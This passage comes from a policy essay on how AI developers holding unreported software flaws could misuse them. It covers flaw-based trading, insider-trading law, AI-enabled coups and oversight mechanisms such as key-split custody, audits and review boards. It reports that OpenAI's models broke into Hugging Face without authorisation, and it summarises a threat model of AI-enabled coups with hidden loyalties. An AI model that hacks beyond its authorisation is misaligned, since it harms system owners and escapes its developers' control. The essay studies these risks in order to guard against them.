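Muddy Waters and Abbott also fought over secrecy. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017) describes a settlement offer that would have barred Muddy Waters from telling the FDA about flaws in Abbott's devices unless it received a subpoena. Even then, it would have had to tell Abbott and wait 14 days before responding. Abbott replied that Muddy Waters had left out the offer's next sentence, which denied any wish to interfere with a government inquiry.

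The companies "quietly settled" in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so no court decided whether the bet against St. Jude was lawful. Patients eventually got safer devices, but MedSec and Muddy Waters stood to earn more if the news alarmed people, and they published it before St. Jude had a patch. An AI developer that traded this way would have the same reason not to let a software maker fix a flaw quietly.

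### Would such trading be illegal?

Mitts and Talley conclude that people who discover a genuine flaw, trade on it and then publish it would "face little scrutiny under current law". Courts have described market manipulation as putting inaccurate information into the market, but what these traders publish is accurate. Insider trading normally requires someone to break a duty of trust, and a person who finds a flaw by studying a product independently usually owes its maker no such duty.

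The law is stricter for a developer's staff. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the theory behind the conviction of a lawyer who had traded on a takeover that his firm's client was secretly planning. He owed no duty to the company whose shares he bought, but he had misused information that belonged to his firm and its client. An Anthropic engineer or outside reviewer who bet against a router manufacturer after reading an unpublished report could face the same charge. Anthropic itself might also be liable for making such a trade if the vendor had shared its code in confidence.

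Employees are also more likely than the firm to trade on this knowledge, because a few million dollars would mean little to a frontier developer but a great deal to one engineer. Mitts and Talley found unusually heavy trading in put options, which gain value when a share price falls, before companies announced data breaches, which suggests that some traders knew in advance. However, those traders may have been employees of the breached companies, and the study covers breaches, not unpatched flaws. According to a Bloomberg column, such trading is probably not very lucrative, since news of a breach often barely lowers the share price.

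Mitts and Talley suggest letting people who find flaws earn a limited trading profit as a reward. Beyond that limit, they would have to tell the affected company and the market about the flaw or stop trading. Small firms like MedSec might need such a reward, but frontier developers don't. A plain ban on trading by the developers and their staff would suit them better.

### When news of Mythos moved share prices

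Investors reacted to Mythos before Anthropic announced it. After internal documents about the model leaked in late March 2026, shares in Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike each fell about 6% in a day and Okta about 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity Stocks Take a Hit* (2026). On 9 April, two days after the announcement, Zscaler fell 11.4%, CrowdStrike 7.5% and Palo Alto 3.9%, while the wider market rose. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto fell even though they were partners in Project Glasswing.

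The losses didn't last. Palo Alto's shares rose 57% in May and CrowdStrike's rose 64%, the best month ever for both, as investors decided that AI would increase demand for security products (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Someone who had bet against CrowdStrike in April and kept the position through May would have lost heavily.

An AI developer's announcement can therefore change the value of other companies by billions of dollars, though not always in a predictable direction. The April share-price falls are not evidence of wrongdoing, and nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic's staff traded on the announcement. The falls are also a poor guide to how investors would respond to an unpatched flaw, because investors were worried about competition from AI rather than a mistake in CrowdStrike's code.

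### Secret use by the firm, its staff or its model

In 2020 Ticketmaster agreed to pay a $10 million fine after its employees repeatedly entered a competitor's computers, looking for business information, with passwords kept by one of the competitor's former employees. An AI developer that knows of unpatched flaws in other people's software could break into the computers of a competitor, a regulator or a newspaper without a former employee's help.

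A developer that used its knowledge of flaws to break into someone's systems would risk prosecution and the loss of its customers' trust, and the victim might detect the break-in. A few employees acting alone might worry less about the company's reputation. Peter Williams sold exploits belonging to Trenchant, an exploit developer, while he was one of its senior managers. Someone in his position at an AI developer might also be able to run private searches for new flaws. A search like the one of OpenBSD would barely show in the company's computing bills.

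The model could also act without any employee's approval. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should. That case shows that a model can hack without authorisation, but not that it would collect flaws and save them for a plan of its own. It would be safer not to let a model under test read the company's stored findings.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

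In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power needs help. Soldiers must obey and officials must keep the state running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse.

The three researchers argue that AI more capable than humans could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader, or a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems it sold to an army. A few people could also keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over. With its hacking skill, for example, they might spy on opponents, cut an army's communications or take control of its automated weapons.

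This argument is about future systems. It requires a lead so large that nobody else can defend against the AI, and in 2026 the leading developers were only months apart. Competitors with similar models could find many of the same flaws and help the owners fix them. Patching would be a less reliable check, since armies are often slow to update their software and a superior model could keep finding new flaws. But the plotters would need many separate systems to fail at about the same time, and their first attacks would warn everyone else.

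Employees might refuse to take part, or tell the police. Davidson and his co-authors would answer that AI could do the work of those who refused. For now, though, people still run the models and the data centres, and a government can arrest those people or cut off the electricity. Even Russia, which had an army as well as skilled hackers, achieved little military effect with its cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022.

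The state's power offers much less protection if the people who command it are part of the plot. A president who already controls soldiers and police could use a developer's hacking tools to watch judges and opponents. The paper also covers coups by heads of government, and a coup of this kind seems more credible than a company seizing a country by itself.

To make such a coup harder, Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share their most advanced systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing would make the hacking ability less exclusive, but more people could then misuse it. That risk is worth taking with organisations that defend important software, provided the developer keeps a record of what they do with the model.

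### What each check would catch

Suppose a developer knows of 4,000 confirmed flaws that it has not yet reported, and a manager is holding back ten of them, all in routers, to please an intelligence agency.

The developer could send an encrypted copy of each finding to outside custodians as soon as the model records it. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key among, say, five organisations so that any three, but no fewer, can open the files. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of losing its piece in a year, the chance that at least three would lose theirs would be about 1 in 13,000. The custodians could open any finding that the vendor had not received after 180 days. That would expose the ten router flaws, but not a flaw that someone had found in a private search and never recorded.

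A limit on how long the developer may keep the details could backfire. If the company had to delete unreported findings after 180 days, the routers would stay unpatched, and the manager could still give the reports to the agency on day 179. The rule should instead require the developer to report each flaw within that time or hand it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. This would prevent the developer from keeping a store of unreported flaws indefinitely, though it could still use the model to rebuild one.

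Publishing the number of flaws a developer holds would show whether its store is large or growing. A total of 4,000 would not draw attention to ten particular flaws, so the developer should also publish how long the findings have been waiting and what kinds of product they affect. If 300 had waited more than six months and an unusual number were in routers, journalists and customers could ask why. However, the developer might have a ready excuse that nobody outside the company could check.

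An independent auditor could look for the ten by sampling the 4,000 findings, but 200 random picks would have only about a 40% chance of including even one. If the ten were among the 300 oldest, 200 random picks from that group would almost certainly include several. The auditor could then ask the router manufacturer whether it had really been too busy to receive a report. Like the custodians, the auditor would probably miss a search that nobody had recorded. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may also be reluctant to complain.

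The developer could also set up a review board like the one in the government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process. There is a private precedent in Meta's Oversight Board, which has made binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram since January 2021. A board for software flaws could include maintainers, hospitals and security experts from other companies. The developer would need its consent for any long delay, so a chief executive could not make the decision alone. But the board could only judge the flaws it saw, and the manager would not submit the ten. The government's board can vote to keep a flaw for government use. A private board should have no such power, and every delay it grants should have an end date.

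Paid help for maintainers would shrink the store of unpatched flaws and remove the most believable excuse for a delay, though it wouldn't catch anyone misusing the flaws. In November 2026, 4,458 of the findings Anthropic had reported had no known patch. If each one took a week of work, 99 people could deal with them in a year, at a cost of about $15 million if each person were paid $150,000. The figures for time and pay are assumptions, and some of the findings are duplicates or false alarms. New people would also need time to learn each project's code. Still, the sum is small for a frontier developer, and maintainers could use it to pay for their own time, which they can't do with the credits Anthropic offers for using its models.

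Outside custody and audits would do the most to stop a developer from deliberately withholding knowledge of flaws. The ordinary backlog of unfixed flaws endangers far more people at present, and funding maintainers would be the most effective way to reduce it.

### Will the new auditors look at stored flaws?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports.

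The accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the auditor assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls cover what the models can do and whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor should therefore examine an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The four commitments do not mention flaws that a model finds lawfully in a downloaded program, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking about the ten router flaws.

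The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not specify a single testing method. A company could ask its auditor to look at stored flaws, but the text does not require it to.

Dario Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI said it would do the same. It is unclear whether the evaluators will see stored findings about software flaws or only test models. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing in four areas, including cybersecurity, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. Such tests would measure how well a model finds flaws, but not what the company does with the flaws it finds.

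The companies that signed the accord have agreed to meet and set common standards, which could still include standards for handling vulnerabilities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The force could recommend that every auditor receive a list of confirmed flaws with the dates on which the developer found and reported each one. An auditor could then see, without the technical details, that ten router flaws had gone unreported for a year, for example.
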